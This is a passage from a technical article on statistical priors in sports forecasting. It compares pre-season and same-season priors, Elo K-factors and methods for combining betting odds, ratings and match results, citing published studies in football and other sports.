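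The widths need more caution. Lopez and colleagues treat the market's probabilities as true, so their model measures changes in the market's estimates. Those estimates also move when bettors learn more about a team that hasn't changed, so σ<sub>week</sub> probably overstates real drift. σ<sub>season</sub> leaves out any error in the market's estimates at the end of last season, so it is too small to use as the width of a prior. The problem is clearest in baseball, where a prior worth 460 games, combined with the 70-game rule, would mean that last season's strengths explain about 85% of the differences between teams, which is hard to believe.

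A τ estimated from whole-season results already includes some of that season's drift, so adding all of the drift again would count it twice.

### What a constant K implies

Elo ratings allow for drift more crudely, because a constant *K* gives every match the same influence. In the 70-game rule, the difference between winning and losing the *n*th game changes a team's estimated win rate by 1/(*n* + 70). The Hardball Times compared this with baseball Elo ratings at *K* = 4, where the change is always about 0.0058. The two are equal at the 104th game, so Elo reacts too slowly in April, and its adjustments don't shrink as the season goes on.

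In a simulation of 10,000 teams with constant strengths and equal starting ratings, Elo underestimated the teams it rated above average after 162 games, giving them an average estimate of 53.5% when their true average was 54.0%. After 1,000 games, it overestimated the teams it rated above average, with an average estimate of 55.3% against a true 54.3%.

A baseball team that starts at the average rating and wins 95 games finishes the season rated like a team with 89 or 90 wins. If it starts with the rating of a 90-win team, its final rating is about 3.5 wins higher.

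To make Elo behave like a prior worth *C* matches, the forecaster can lower *K* as the season goes on:

$$K_n\approx\frac{695}{C+n}$$

With *C* = 18, *K* falls from 37 in the first match to 20 in the seventeenth. If teams' strengths drift, *K* should stop falling at some point. The Glicko system stores a separate uncertainty for each team's rating, which grows when the team hasn't played.

### Learning which teams have changed

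Using the same prior width for every team is a compromise between what suits stable teams and what suits teams that change suddenly. Girona finished third in Spain in 2023–24 and sixteenth the year after, while most clubs moved much less.

One solution is to mix a narrow prior with a wide one. Suppose a strong team has a prior centred on 1, which means a 73% chance of beating an average team. The forecaster gives 90% probability to the narrow prior (standard deviation 0.2), which assumes little has changed, and 10% to the wide prior (standard deviation 1), which allows for large changes. If the team wins seven of its first ten matches against average opponents, the probability of the wide prior falls to about 6%. If it wins only two, that probability rises to about 73%, and the old rating loses most of its influence.

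Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli built a football model on this idea in *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*. It divides each season into two halves and centres each team's attack and defence on their values in the previous half. In the August 2025 version, all teams shared one width per half-season for attack and another for defence. Letting the widths change between half-seasons didn't always help. In the last three rounds of the 2024–25 Bundesliga, an older method with constant widths had a lower Brier score in five of six goals models.

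The version that Macrì-Demartino and colleagues published in June 2026 gives each team its own widths in every half-season. The narrow part of the mixture has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which allows a team's scoring rate to change by about 12%. The wide part typically has a standard deviation of 0.5, which allows a change of about 65%.

The test covered the second halves of two seasons in three leagues, using only results from before each half began. Of the three rival methods, one uses the same width for everything, one uses separate widths for attack and defence, and one adds width at the summer and winter breaks. The table gives each method's Brier score with its best goals model.

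| Second half of | League | New model | Best rival | Betting market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Bundesliga | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.580 |
| 2023–24 | Premier League | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.513 |
| 2023–24 | La Liga | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| 2024–25 | Bundesliga | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.621 |
| 2024–25 | Premier League | 0.576 | 0.578 | 0.565 |
| 2024–25 | La Liga | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The new method's gains over the best rival averaged 0.003. Across all 30 combinations of season, league and goals model, it had the lowest score in 20, tied for lowest in two and lost to at least one rival in eight. The market was ahead in all six tests, by an average of 0.015, but bookmakers could update their odds before every match, while the model stopped learning at mid-season. In a separate test on the final round of 2024–25, the model beat the market in Germany and England but lost in Spain. Each of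 those rounds has only nine or ten matches, so this is very weak evidence.

The small gains are not surprising, because before a new period starts the model has no results to show which teams have changed. It can use only how stable each team was in the past. Its flexibility should help more after a few weeks of results, but the half-season tests don't measure that.

### Signs of a wrong width

The next table gives two teams' chances of winning their next match, estimated with the equation for a normal prior. Both teams play only average opponents, in a sport without draws.

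| Standard deviation of the prior | Worth in matches | Average team after 3 wins from 3 | Strong team (73%) after 2 wins from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 58% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 80% | 29% |

With the narrowest prior, the model ignores the strong team's collapse. With the widest, three wins turn an average team into a likely champion.

Errors in the prior's width are usually less obvious, but they leave a pattern in past forecasts. If the prior is too narrow, teams that do better than expected in the first month keep beating their updated forecasts in the second. If it is too wide, those teams fall short in the second month because the model gave the first month too much weight. With the right width, early surprises don't predict later errors. The forecaster can also divide each past difference between θ̂ and *m* by its expected size, √(τ² + *s*²). These ratios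 should have a standard deviation of about 1, and a larger standard deviation means the prior is too narrow.

A common mistake is to drop the prior on a fixed date. In the mid-to-late 2000s, TeamRankings started each NFL team at its final rating from the previous season and reduced that rating's weight to zero by Week 6. Since 2011 it has used a more detailed pre-season model, and it found that giving the model's ratings some weight through the end of the season improved predictions in the final weeks. The company was describing its own product and didn't report how large the improvement was.

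The arithmetic supports the finding, however. If strengths are constant, a prior worth 18 games has 78% of the weight after five games and 53% after 16. If strengths drift as much as Lopez and colleagues estimated for the NFL, which is probably too much, about 29% of a team's pre-season lead still remains in its estimate before the seventeenth game. The head start over a same-season prior should therefore shrink during an NFL season but not disappear.

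## Pre-season priors against priors from the same season

A same-season prior ignores betting odds and ratings from past seasons and starts every team at the league average. This needs less data and treats all teams alike, but makes early forecasts less accurate. How much less accurate depends on how quickly results show which teams are good.

### Building a prior from the table so far

After a few rounds, some teams have a much better goal difference than others, partly through strength and partly through luck. Heuer and Rubner (2008), in *Fitness, chance, and myths*, separated the two in the German Bundesliga from the 1987–88 season onwards. After *N* matches, the variance of the teams' goal differences per match was

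$$0.215+\frac{3.03}{N}$$

The first number is the variance in strength, which stays the same all season. The second term is luck, which averages out as teams play more matches. To estimate a team's strength, the forecaster multiplies its goal difference per match by the share of the variance that comes from strength:

$$a_N=\frac{0.215}{0.215+3.03/N}\approx\frac{N}{N+14}$$

A team with a goal difference of +9 after six matches has averaged +1.5 per match. The formula multiplies that by 0.3 to get 0.45, which gives a forecast of about +13 over the remaining 28 matches. Continuing at the team's current average would give +42. It takes more matches to judge a team's strength from points than from goals, because a 1–0 win earns as many points as a 6–0 win, so for points the 14 in the formula becomes about 22.

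The value of 0.215 comes from some twenty seasons. A forecaster who wants to use only the current table has to subtract the luck term from the variance observed so far, which works badly early in the season. After five rounds the expected variance is 0.82, including 0.61 from luck. But a variance calculated from only 18 teams is typically wrong by about a third, or 0.28, which is more than the 0.215 being estimated. In nearly a quarter of seasons the subtraction would give a negative number, and the forecaster would have to treat all teams as equally strong. Taking the spread from earlier seasons of the same league is better, though all teams still start with the same estimated strength because the spread doesn't show which of them are good.

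In *Mixed Models and Shrinkage Estimation for Balanced and Unbalanced Designs*, Bao and Booth (2021) tested this kind of borrowing on the 17 Premier League seasons from 2001–02 to 2017–18. Their model gives each team one strength at home and another away, and pulls both towards the average. They fitted it to each team's first seven home games, which amounts to about 14 matches per team, and ranked the teams by the sum of their two strengths. These rankings differed from the final table by an average of 2.74 places. When they also used the previous season to help estimate the model's variances, without carrying over any team's strength, the error fell to 2.54 places.

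The model did much worse at picking single results. It was right in 47.9% of the 4,080 remaining matches, while always picking the home team would have been right in 47.3%. This is partly because Bao and Booth made the model pick a realistic number of draws, although a draw is rarely the most likely result.

American college football is harder to rate from one season, because around 700 teams play only about 3,600 games and several finish unbeaten. Ashburn and Colvert (2006), in *A Bayesian Mean-Value Approach with a Self-Consistently Determined Prior Distribution*, rate these teams from wins and defeats alone. Their program starts every team at zero, estimates the ratings with a provisional spread, and then recalculates the spread from those ratings:

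$$\text{spread}^2=\text{variance of the estimated ratings}+\text{average squared uncertainty of a rating}$$

The program repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change. It has to add the uncertainty because pulling teams towards the average leaves their estimated ratings closer together than their true strengths. Most games are within a division or conference, so the final version pulls each team towards the average of its scheduled opponents rather than the average of all 700 teams.

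Ashburn and Colvert checked the spread using groups of three teams that had all played each other. If all teams were equal, each team would win one game and lose one in 25% of these groups. The estimated spread implied 8.8% to 9.8% for the 2001 to 2005 seasons, and the actual figures were 8.9% to 9.5%. The spread therefore seems about right, but this check does not test how well the ratings forecast later games.

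### The case for a level start

Fairness is the main reason to start teams level in an official ranking. When Ashburn and Colvert wrote, the Bowl Championship Series used polls and computer rankings to choose the two teams for the college football title game. From 2002, the organisers made the computer rankings exclude margins of victory for the sake of fairness, even though margins contain useful information.

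The method also needs only a list of results, so a forecaster can apply it to a youth league or a season from the 1920s, for which there may be no odds or squad values. It needs no special rule for promoted teams either.

A same-season prior treats promoted teams as equal to the rest of the league, which is usually too generous. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* recounts that Huddersfield Town, promoted to the Premier League in 2017, took seven points from their first three matches. With the Bundesliga figures for points, a same-season prior gives that start a weight of only 12% and predicts a final total of 59 points. Starting from one point per match, a plausible value for a promoted club, the same calculation gives 48. Huddersfield finished with 37, so the first forecast was 22 points too high and the second 11.

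Forecasters also can't use one season's results to compare groups of teams that never met that season. Ashburn and Colvert had to leave out one small-college conference whose members played only each other. Ratings from earlier seasons would not have helped there, but they make such comparisons possible in many cups and international competitions.

### The head start

The cost of a level start is easiest to measure in matches. Suppose team strengths in a league have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale. A forecaster who starts all teams at the average has a typical error of 0.6, and so has information of 1/0.6² = 2.78 about each team. If a pre-season prior leaves a typical error of 0.4, its information is 1/0.4² = 6.25. Each match adds about 0.24, the Bradley–Terry value when one team has a 60% chance. The pre-season prior is therefore worth a head start of

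$$\frac{1/0.4^2-1/0.6^2}{0.24}\approx 14.5\ \text{matches}$$

A forecaster who starts with all teams level needs 14 or 15 matches to know as much as a forecaster with a pre-season prior knew on opening day. By then the second forecaster has seen those matches too, so is still 14.5 matches ahead. At the end of a 38-match season, the first forecaster knows about as much as the second did after 23 or 24 matches.

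The lead stays the same number of matches, but its effect on forecasts shrinks because an extra match matters less when there are already many. The last column of the table gives the resulting difference in log loss. Errors in two teams' strengths increase the log loss for a match between them by roughly half the match's information times the variance of the error in the gap between their strengths. If the two errors are independent and equal in size, the increase is 0.24 times the squared error in one team's strength.

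| Matches played | Error with pre-season prior | Error with same-season prior | Extra log loss per match from starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.019 |
| 19 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.011 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| 38 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

By mid-season, the extra log loss from starting all teams level has fallen by more than three-quarters. For comparison, the choice of method for removing the bookmaker's margin changed log loss by about 0.001 at most.

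The head start depends strongly on how accurate the pre-season prior is. It falls to 5 matches if the prior leaves an error of 0.5 instead of 0.4, and rises to 35, almost a full season, if the error is 0.3.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the opponents' strengths, but these are also uncertain, which makes each result less informative. On the opening day, this uncertainty reduces the information in a match by about 8% for the level-start forecaster and 4% for the other, so the true head start is slightly longer than 14.5.

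The calculation also assumes that strengths don't drift during the season. If they do, older information becomes less useful and the lead measured in matches shrinks too. Heuer and Rubner looked for drift by splitting each Bundesliga season into quarters. Goal differences in the first quarter were as closely related to those in the fourth as to those in the second, and the relationship weakened only across the summer break. Drift within a season therefore seems small in the Bundesliga. However, *A statistical view on team handball results* (2012) found a small decline over the season in handball.

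Football teams do have short slumps, however. After four defeats in a row, a Bundesliga team's chance of winning its next two matches was about 30% below its normal level for that season, and the team took around six matches to recover. Teams also did slightly worse after four wins in a row. A forecaster should therefore not raise a team's rating for a winning run beyond what the individual results justify.

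### How much an early table reveals

After one match, luck accounts for about 95% of the variance in Bundesliga goal differences. Luck and strength contribute equally after 14 matches for goal difference and after 22 for points. In the final table, luck still accounts for 30% of the variance in goal difference and 36% in points. If two teams finish ten points apart, there is a 24% chance that the lower-placed team is better.

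The first half of a season is only a moderate guide to the second. The correlation between the two halves was 0.55 for goal difference and 0.49 for points. Heuer and Rubner also calculated the typical error in predicting a team's goal difference over the last 17 matches. It is about 10.5 goals with no information about the team, just under 9 with the goal difference from the first 17 matches, and about 7 with perfect knowledge of the team's strength. Half a season of results therefore gives about half of the possible improvement.

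Jurman's *Seasonal Linear Predictivity in National Football Championships* appears to show that league tables are more predictive than this. It covers 425 championships in 22 European divisions from 1993–94 to 2013–14. For each of 7,768 team seasons, Jurman fitted a straight line to the points won so far and extended it to the final round. With ten rounds left, the forecasts missed the final total by 4.4 points on average and the final position by about 1.9 places in a league of 20.

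Most of this accuracy comes from points that the teams had already won. Jurman also applied the method to random sequences of results, where a team's past results could not predict its future ones. The average error was 5.0 points, compared with 4.7 across all the forecasts for real teams. The forecasts also weren't made very early in the season. The longest covered the last 20 rounds, so in a 38-round league the line was always based on at least 18 matches.

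The paper also reports near-perfect success in naming the top and bottom teams, but those figures are hard to believe. According to the paper, with ten rounds left the method correctly named all of the top six in all 425 championships, even though its forecasts miss the average team's position by almost two places.

Jurman compared the method with betting odds in only one case, relegation from the Premier League in 2012–13. From the 18th round onwards, the straight lines always predicted the three teams that went down, Queens Park Rangers, Reading and Wigan. The bookmakers had considered Southampton and Norwich likelier to go down than Queens Park Rangers. Their odds implied a 32% chance for Southampton and 17% for Queens Park Rangers, before removing the margin. (The study quotes odds as profit per unit staked, since one bookmaker's 1.00 on Reading would otherwise pay no profit.) But the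 odds dated from before the season, while the lines used at least 18 matches. Jurman also calls the example "particularly favorable", so it is weak evidence on whether early tables beat odds in general.

### This season's results against earlier seasons

Brown, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Modeling of Lower-Level English Club Soccer Using Crowd-Sourced Player Valuations*, forecast matches in the top four English divisions. For in-season forecasts, they rated teams on the first 80% of a season and predicted the last 20%. For out-of-season forecasts, they rated teams only on matches from earlier seasons. One of their methods, Massey ratings, fits the differences between teams' ratings to the goal differences in past matches.

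The two kinds of forecast cover different matches, so their Brier scores are not directly comparable. The table instead compares each forecast with the betting odds on the same matches. A value of 100% would mean that the ratings improved on a forecast based only on home advantage by as much as the odds did.

| Division | Rated on this season | Rated on earlier seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 75% | 63% |
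| Championship | 41% | 22% |
| League One | 75% | 29% |
| League Two | 49% | −6% |

Current-season results predicted better than older results in all four divisions, and in League Two using the older results was worse than not using them. But the comparison was biased toward the current season. The in-season ratings drew on at least 30 matches per team, so they were never tested in the early weeks, when a pre-season prior matters most. The out-of-season ratings also gave a match from many years ago the same weight as one from the previous spring, which no sensible pre-season prior would do.

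Brown and colleagues also used the old ratings to predict the order of the final table. They put about 77% of all pairs of teams in the right order in the Premier League but only 55% in League Two, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding squad values raised accuracy to 79% in the Premier League and 58% in League Two.

Much of the Premier League's predictability comes from six rich clubs. When Brown and colleagues removed all matches involving those clubs, the margin by which another set of ratings beat the home-advantage forecast fell from 0.0166 to 0.0015. A pre-season prior should therefore stay ahead of a same-season prior for a much shorter time in the lower divisions, where the best teams leave every summer and past seasons are less useful for predicting how the remaining teams will do.

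Other studies leave out the early weeks of the season. Ley and colleagues, in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, trained their models on two years of matches but left out the first five rounds of every Premier League season because they had no good estimate of the promoted teams' strength. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) considers bets only when the home team has played at least six matches and has at least six left, which removes 35% of its Premier League matches.

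Both choices are reasonable for comparing match models, but they hide most of the effect of the prior. In the head-start example, the first five rounds account for 13% of the matches but about a third of the pre-season prior's total advantage. Such studies also overstate the accuracy that a forecaster who has to start in August can expect.

### The closest thing to a direct test

In *Optimizing the Prediction Process*, Heuer and Rubner (2014) added information to one model step by step and scored every version on the same Bundesliga matches from 2002–03 to 2006–07. They measured a team's strength by the number of chances on goal it created and allowed, as counted by a sports magazine. Chances are more frequent than goals, so luck affects them less. They estimated that strength outweighs luck in a team's chances after five or six matches, but in its goals only after 14.

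The table gives the log loss of each version, with the bookmaker Oddset for comparison.

| Information used | First 10 matches | All 34 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 1.073 | 1.057 |
| Plus this season's matches | 1.054 | 1.013 |
| Plus last season's matches | 1.027 | 1.004 |
| Plus squad values before the season | 1.019 | 1.000 |
| Oddset | 1.025 | 1.012 |

The version that uses only this season's matches is in effect a same-season prior. In the first ten matches, it improved on the home-advantage forecast by 0.019. Adding pre-season information improved the forecast by a further 0.035, almost twice as much, and 0.027 of that came from last season's matches.

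This advantage shrank quickly. The two columns together imply that the pre-season information improved the forecasts by only about 0.004 per match from the eleventh match onwards. The head-start example gives 0.031 for the first ten matches, close to the real figure, but 0.010 for the later ones, more than twice the real figure. The later gap is probably due to the use of chances, which reveal a team's strength faster than wins and defeats do.

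Heuer and Rubner's errors also give a rough estimate of the head start in the Bundesliga. After 17 matches, the typical error in a team's estimated strength was 0.22 goals per match using only this season's chances and 0.19 using last season's as well. Adding last season's chances therefore helped about as much as seven more matches of data, although the two errors are rounded, so the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 11. The weight on last season's chances also fell slowly. They counted about as much as this season's after 12 matches and still had half of their original weight after 17.

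The model's weights for each season were estimated from all the other seasons between 1995–96 and 2010–11, including later ones, so its scores are slightly better than a real forecaster could have achieved. This applies to every version of the model, so it should not affect the comparison between them much. It matters more for the comparison with Oddset, which the full model beat by 0.012 over all matches. In the first ten matches, the full model led by 0.006, with an uncertainty of 0.009, so neither was clearly better.

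### An experiment that changes only the prior

No published study seems to have compared a same-season prior with a prior from title odds or Elo in a national league, using the same match model and fixtures. Heuer and Rubner's comparison keeps the fixtures and the type of model fixed, but its pre-season information consists of scoring chances and squad values. Foulley's Champions League test changed only the rating in the prior, and the version that gave all teams the same starting rating did worst, but the test covered a single season of a cup.

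The experiment would not be difficult. The forecaster takes one match model, with fixed values for home advantage and draws, and runs it through the same past seasons with three different priors:

1. **Level start.** All teams begin at the league average, with a spread taken from earlier seasons.
2. **Level start with a correction for promotion.** Promoted teams begin at the average strength of past promoted teams, and the others share a slightly higher average.
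3. **Full pre-season prior.** Each team begins at the strength implied by its title odds or Elo rating, with a width estimated from earlier seasons.

After each round, the forecaster gives all three versions the same results. The forecaster compares their log loss match by match and groups the differences by the number of matches played. The version with the promotion correction is worth including because it needs almost no data, and if it captured most of the gain from the full prior, few people would need odds.

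The number of seasons matters more than the choice of match model. If the head-start example is realistic, the full prior should beat the level start by about 0.039 per match over the first five rounds. For a single match, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.28. Ten seasons of a 20-team league contain 500 such matches, which reduces the standard error to 0.0125, so the expected advantage would be about three standard errors. In the last nine rounds the expected advantage is 0.005, and an equally clear result would take about 40 seasons, which the forecaster could get by combining several leagues.

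### When the same-season prior should win

A pre-season prior with the right width should forecast at least as well as a level start on average, because the forecaster would widen a poor prior until it had little influence. A prior that is too narrow can do worse, but only if the ratings are much less accurate than the forecaster thinks. Suppose the forecaster assumes a typical error of 0.4. On the opening day, the level start is better only if the true error exceeds 0.6. After ten matches the threshold falls to about 0.56, because a forecaster who trusts the prior too much also gives the new results too little weight.

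Out-of-date ratings can forecast poorly. This happened in Brown and colleagues' League Two forecasts, because few of the players from several seasons ago were still at the same clubs. It can also happen after a long interruption, or when a national team has played only a handful of matches since its last tournament.

A pre-season prior can be far off for a club that has rebuilt its squad. Suppose a club's rating implies a strength of −0.6, but a new owner has bought players who raise its true strength to 0.4. After ten matches against average opponents, the average estimate of its strength would be −0.32 with the pre-season prior and 0.19 with the same-season prior. This is mainly a problem for Elo ratings, since title odds react to transfers before the season starts. A forecaster without odds can give the rebuilt club a wide prior centred on average strength and use the ratings for every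 other club.

**In a new league**, the teams may never have played each other or shared an opponent. If so, their old ratings are on different scales, and the forecaster has to give every team the same starting rating and take the spread of team strength from a similar competition, preferably in the same sport. That spread determines how strongly to pull each team's estimate towards the average. A league where luck and strength contribute equally to teams' records after 14 matches needs a much weaker pull than baseball, where that takes about 70.

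## Combining odds, ratings and results in one forecast

In an established league, a forecaster usually has title odds, ratings from earlier seasons and, after a few weeks, new results. A forecaster who adds a rating to the odds as if it were separate evidence counts much of the same information twice. Bookmakers and bettors can look up Elo ratings and last season's table before they set odds or place bets, and they lose money if they ignore them.

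### The best weights for two related estimates

Suppose the title odds give an estimate of a team's strength with a typical error σ<sub>1</sub> of 0.4, and its Elo rating gives another with a typical error σ<sub>2</sub> of 0.5. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If the odds get weight *w* and Elo gets 1 − *w*, the weight that makes the error of the average as small as possible is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

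and the variance of the remaining error is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

| Correlation of errors | Weight on odds | Weight on Elo | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 39% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 140% | −40% | 0.39 |

Adding Elo reduces the error from 0.40 to 0.31 if the two errors are independent, but does not reduce it if their correlation is 0.8. We would expect a correlation of 0.8 if the odds already fully reflect the Elo rating, because Elo's error would then be the odds' error plus some unrelated error, which makes the correlation equal to σ<sub>1</sub>/σ<sub>2</sub>. Above 0.8, the formula gives Elo a negative weight. A negative weight estimated from real data is more likely to be noise than a real effect, so setting it to zero is safer.

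If the correlation is 0.8 but the forecaster assumes independence and uses weights of 61% and 39%, the average has a typical error of 0.42, slightly worse than the odds alone, while the forecaster believes the error is 0.31. At 0.24 units of information per match, the forecaster treats the prior as worth 43 matches when it is worth 24. The best guess is barely less accurate, but the prior is much too narrow, so new results will shift it too slowly.

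Past seasons can supply the weight. For each team, the forecaster takes the strength that the season's results alone later implied, and asks how far it lay along the line from the Elo estimate to the odds estimate. If Elo gave 0.20, the odds gave 0.50 and the results implied 0.44, the answer is 80% of the way. A regression does this for all teams at once:

$$\hat\theta-m_{\text{Elo}}=w\,(m_{\text{odds}}-m_{\text{Elo}})+\text{error}$$

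The slope *w* is the weight in the formula above. Luck in the results makes the estimate of *w* less precise but doesn't bias it. With the errors in this example and a correlation of 0.8, ten seasons of a 20-team league would give *w* a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to distinguish a weight of 80% from one of 100%. This matters little, because a weight that is wrong by 0.2 raises the typical error only from 0.400 to 0.404. That may be why an equal-weight average of Elo and squad values did as well as estimated weights in European club matches. The forecaster should measure the width of the prior from the past errors of the combined estimate, because adding up the information in its parts would bring back the double counting.

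This season's results are easier to add. The luck in matches played after August is unrelated to the errors in August's odds, so Bayes' rule can combine those odds with the results. October's title odds already reflect September's results, so adding those results again would count them twice. A forecaster can use August's odds with every result since, or October's odds with only the results that follow.

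### Mixing two scoring rates

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, put the weights inside a goals model. In match *m*, the home team's goals follow a Poisson distribution with mean

$$p_m\,\theta_m+(1-p_m)\,\lambda_m$$

Here θ<sub>m</sub> is a scoring rate based on past results, λ<sub>m</sub> is a rate based on the odds for that match, and *p<sub>m</sub>* is a weight between 0 and 1. The away team has its own three numbers.

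The historical rate comes from attack and defence strengths, which the model centres each season on their values in the season before. For the other rate, Egidi and colleagues remove the bookmaker's margin and look for the two Poisson means that reproduce the remaining probabilities. Odds that imply 46% for a home win, 26% for a draw and 28% for an away win correspond to about 1.5 and 1.1 goals. Each of seven bookmakers gives one such pair, and the model treats the seven as noisy readings of λ. If the historical rate for the home team is 1.9 and the weight is 0.5, the mixed rate is 1.7. (Anyone reproducing the method should match the home-win and away-win probabilities separately. The two equations printed in the paper are equivalent to each other, so they can't determine two rates.)

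They estimated the model on nine seasons of the top English, German, Italian and Spanish divisions, from 2007–08 to 2015–16, and tested it on the tenth season. The table gives the average probability assigned to the actual result.

| League, 2016–17 | Mixed model | Odds, Shin's method | Odds, proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga | 40.1% | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| Premier League | 43.5% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
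| La Liga | 45.5% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Serie A | 44.3% | 45.5% | 45.1% |

Adding nine seasons of history to the odds produced forecasts that scored slightly worse than the odds alone. The score rewards forecasters for exaggerating the favourite's chances, so the size of the gap is unreliable. But the table contains no evidence that adding the history improved the forecasts.

The weights may be part of the reason. In the Bundesliga, Egidi and colleagues found that the two sources contributed comparable amounts of information. But their model has a separate weight for each team in each match, or 5,508 weights for 2,754 matches. One team's goals in one match contain almost no information about a weight, so each estimate stays close to its prior, which favours neither source. A single weight for the whole league would have been a better test. If the odds already contain most of the history, the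 weight on history should be close to zero, and raising it to about half would make the forecasts slightly worse.

The method also needs a change before it can forecast a whole season in August, because bookmakers offer odds on most matches only shortly before they are played. The paper gives Chelsea a 14% chance of the 2016–17 title and attributes this low figure to the club's poor previous season and the model's lack of information on transfers and managers. Any bookmaker's odds would have reflected Chelsea's recent hiring of Antonio Conte, so the title forecast seems to rest mainly on the historical rates. Without match odds, a pre-season forecaster can calculate λ from team strengths inferred from title odds or points lines.

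### Feeding odds into Elo

Another way to combine the two is to keep the Elo system and replace the results with odds. Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, calculate the home team's expected score from the odds, counting a draw as half a win, and use it where Elo would use the actual score:

$$R'=R+K\left(p_{\text{win}}+\tfrac12\,p_{\text{draw}}-E\right)$$

The calculation updates ratings from the betting odds, not the match result. If two teams have equal ratings and home advantage is worth 80 points, as in the study, the home team's expected score *E* is 0.613. If the odds imply an expected score of 0.70, perhaps because the club has bought a new striker, its rating rises by 175 × (0.70 − 0.613), or about 15 points, even if it then loses.

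The best *K* for this system was 175, compared with 14 for ordinary Elo. *K* can be much larger with odds because they contain far less luck than a single result. With a *K* of 175, each match closes about a quarter of the gap between a team's rating and the rating its odds imply, if the opponent's rating is right. After eight matches, a tenth of the gap remains. With a *K* of 14, each match closes about 2% of the gap.

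Wunderlich and Memmert tested the system on almost 15,000 matches in the same four leagues and the two main European cups. They used the first two seasons to let the ratings stabilize, the next three to convert rating differences into probabilities, and the last five, from 2012–13 to 2016–17, to score the forecasts. They report log loss in base 2, and the last column gives it in natural logarithms.

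| Forecast | Log loss, base 2 | Natural log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the match itself | 1.380 | 0.956 |
| Elo updated with earlier odds | 1.391 | 0.964 |
| Elo updated with goals | 1.401 | 0.971 |
| Elo updated with results | 1.403 | 0.973 |

Replacing results with odds closed half of the gap between ordinary Elo and the match odds. The advantage over both ordinary versions was highly significant, and the odds-based version beat the goals version at every *K* from 20 to 500, though not significantly at 20 or 500. So the odds before a match contain more information about the teams' future strength than the result does.

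The rating can't forecast matches more accurately than the odds it comes from, and Wunderlich and Memmert did not expect it to. It stores one number per team, while the odds on a match also reflect injuries, line-ups, motivation and the latest result. The rating is useful as a pre-season prior because it separates a team's lasting strength from these temporary factors.

To build that prior, a forecaster takes each team's odds-based rating at the end of May. In the study, promoted teams take over the ratings of the relegated ones. These ratings predate the summer's transfers, but the odds on the first round of fixtures are available before the season starts and allow one early update. After that, the forecaster can get a good rating either by continuing with the odds each week or by updating the August rating with results, but doing both counts every result twice.

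Results-based and odds-based ratings can diverge widely during a season. When Borussia Dortmund were last in the Bundesliga in February 2015, their results-based rating had fallen by almost 100 points, while their odds-based rating had barely moved. They finished second and third in the next two seasons. When Leicester won the Premier League in 2015–16, their results-based rating rose by about 130 points and their odds-based rating by about 60. But the odds-based rating had started about 50 points higher, so the two were only about 20 points apart going into the following season. Wunderlich and Memmert chose both clubs as striking cases, so the evidence for the method is the log loss rather than these examples.

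### Letting an algorithm choose the weights

With more than two sources, working out every correlation by hand is impractical. The research group from Innsbruck and Dortmund leaves the weighting to a machine-learning algorithm. For the 2026 World Cup, Zeileis lists four main inputs for each team:

- **Results-based ability** comes from a goals model of eight years of international matches, with more weight on recent ones.
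- **Odds-based ability** comes from the title odds of 24 bookmakers, through inverse simulation.
- **Player ratings** link the goal difference in each stretch of a match, for example between two substitutions, to the players on the pitch. The group averages them over the squad.
- **Squad value** is the average Transfermarkt value of the players.

The remaining inputs are less informative and include Elo and FIFA ratings, the number of players at Champions League clubs and the country's income per person. The algorithm uses the difference between the two teams on each measure.

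The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits past matches into groups, for example by whether one team's odds-based ability exceeds the other's by a certain amount. It then splits each group by another measure and predicts the average number of goals in each resulting group. This method handles overlapping sources without assuming they are independent. Once a tree has grouped matches by the odds, the teams' Elo differences within a group are fairly similar too, so splitting again by Elo improves the prediction only if Elo adds new information.

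The group trained the forest on about 535 matches from the ten men's World Cups and European Championships between 2006 and 2024, which is not much data for learning how to weigh this many related inputs. The forest predicts each team's goals, and 100,000 simulations of the tournament turn these predictions into title chances. According to the University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup*, Spain had a 14.5% chance of winning, England and France 12.4% each, Germany 11.2%, Portugal 8.9%, Argentina 8.2%, the Netherlands 5.6% and Brazil 4.7%.

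The forecast differed noticeably from the odds it used. It ranked Germany fourth, close behind the leading three, while many bookmakers ranked them seventh. It also rated Brazil and Argentina lower than the odds did. Such differences improve a forecast only if the other inputs contain something the bookmakers missed or underweighted. They may, but the forest was trained on a few hundred matches and could also have given the odds too little weight.

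Using so many inputs makes timing difficult. The squads of all 48 teams became final only days before the group published its forecast, and two of the four main inputs depend on those squads.

### What published season forecasts use

The forecasts that newspapers and broadcasters publish before a season use very different mixtures of sources, and few of them state the weights.

| Forecast | Source of the starting strengths | Betting odds |
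|---|---|---|
| Opta, Premier League | Past and recent performance, transfer spending, odds | Yes, according to Sky |
| Sky, Premier League | Past and recent performance, transfer spending, odds | Yes |
| Silver Bulletin, NFL | Last season's rating and projected player value, half each | None listed |
| FiveThirtyEight, NFL (2015) | Last season's rating, pulled towards the average | None listed |
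| ESPN, NFL | Odds as an initial factor | Yes |
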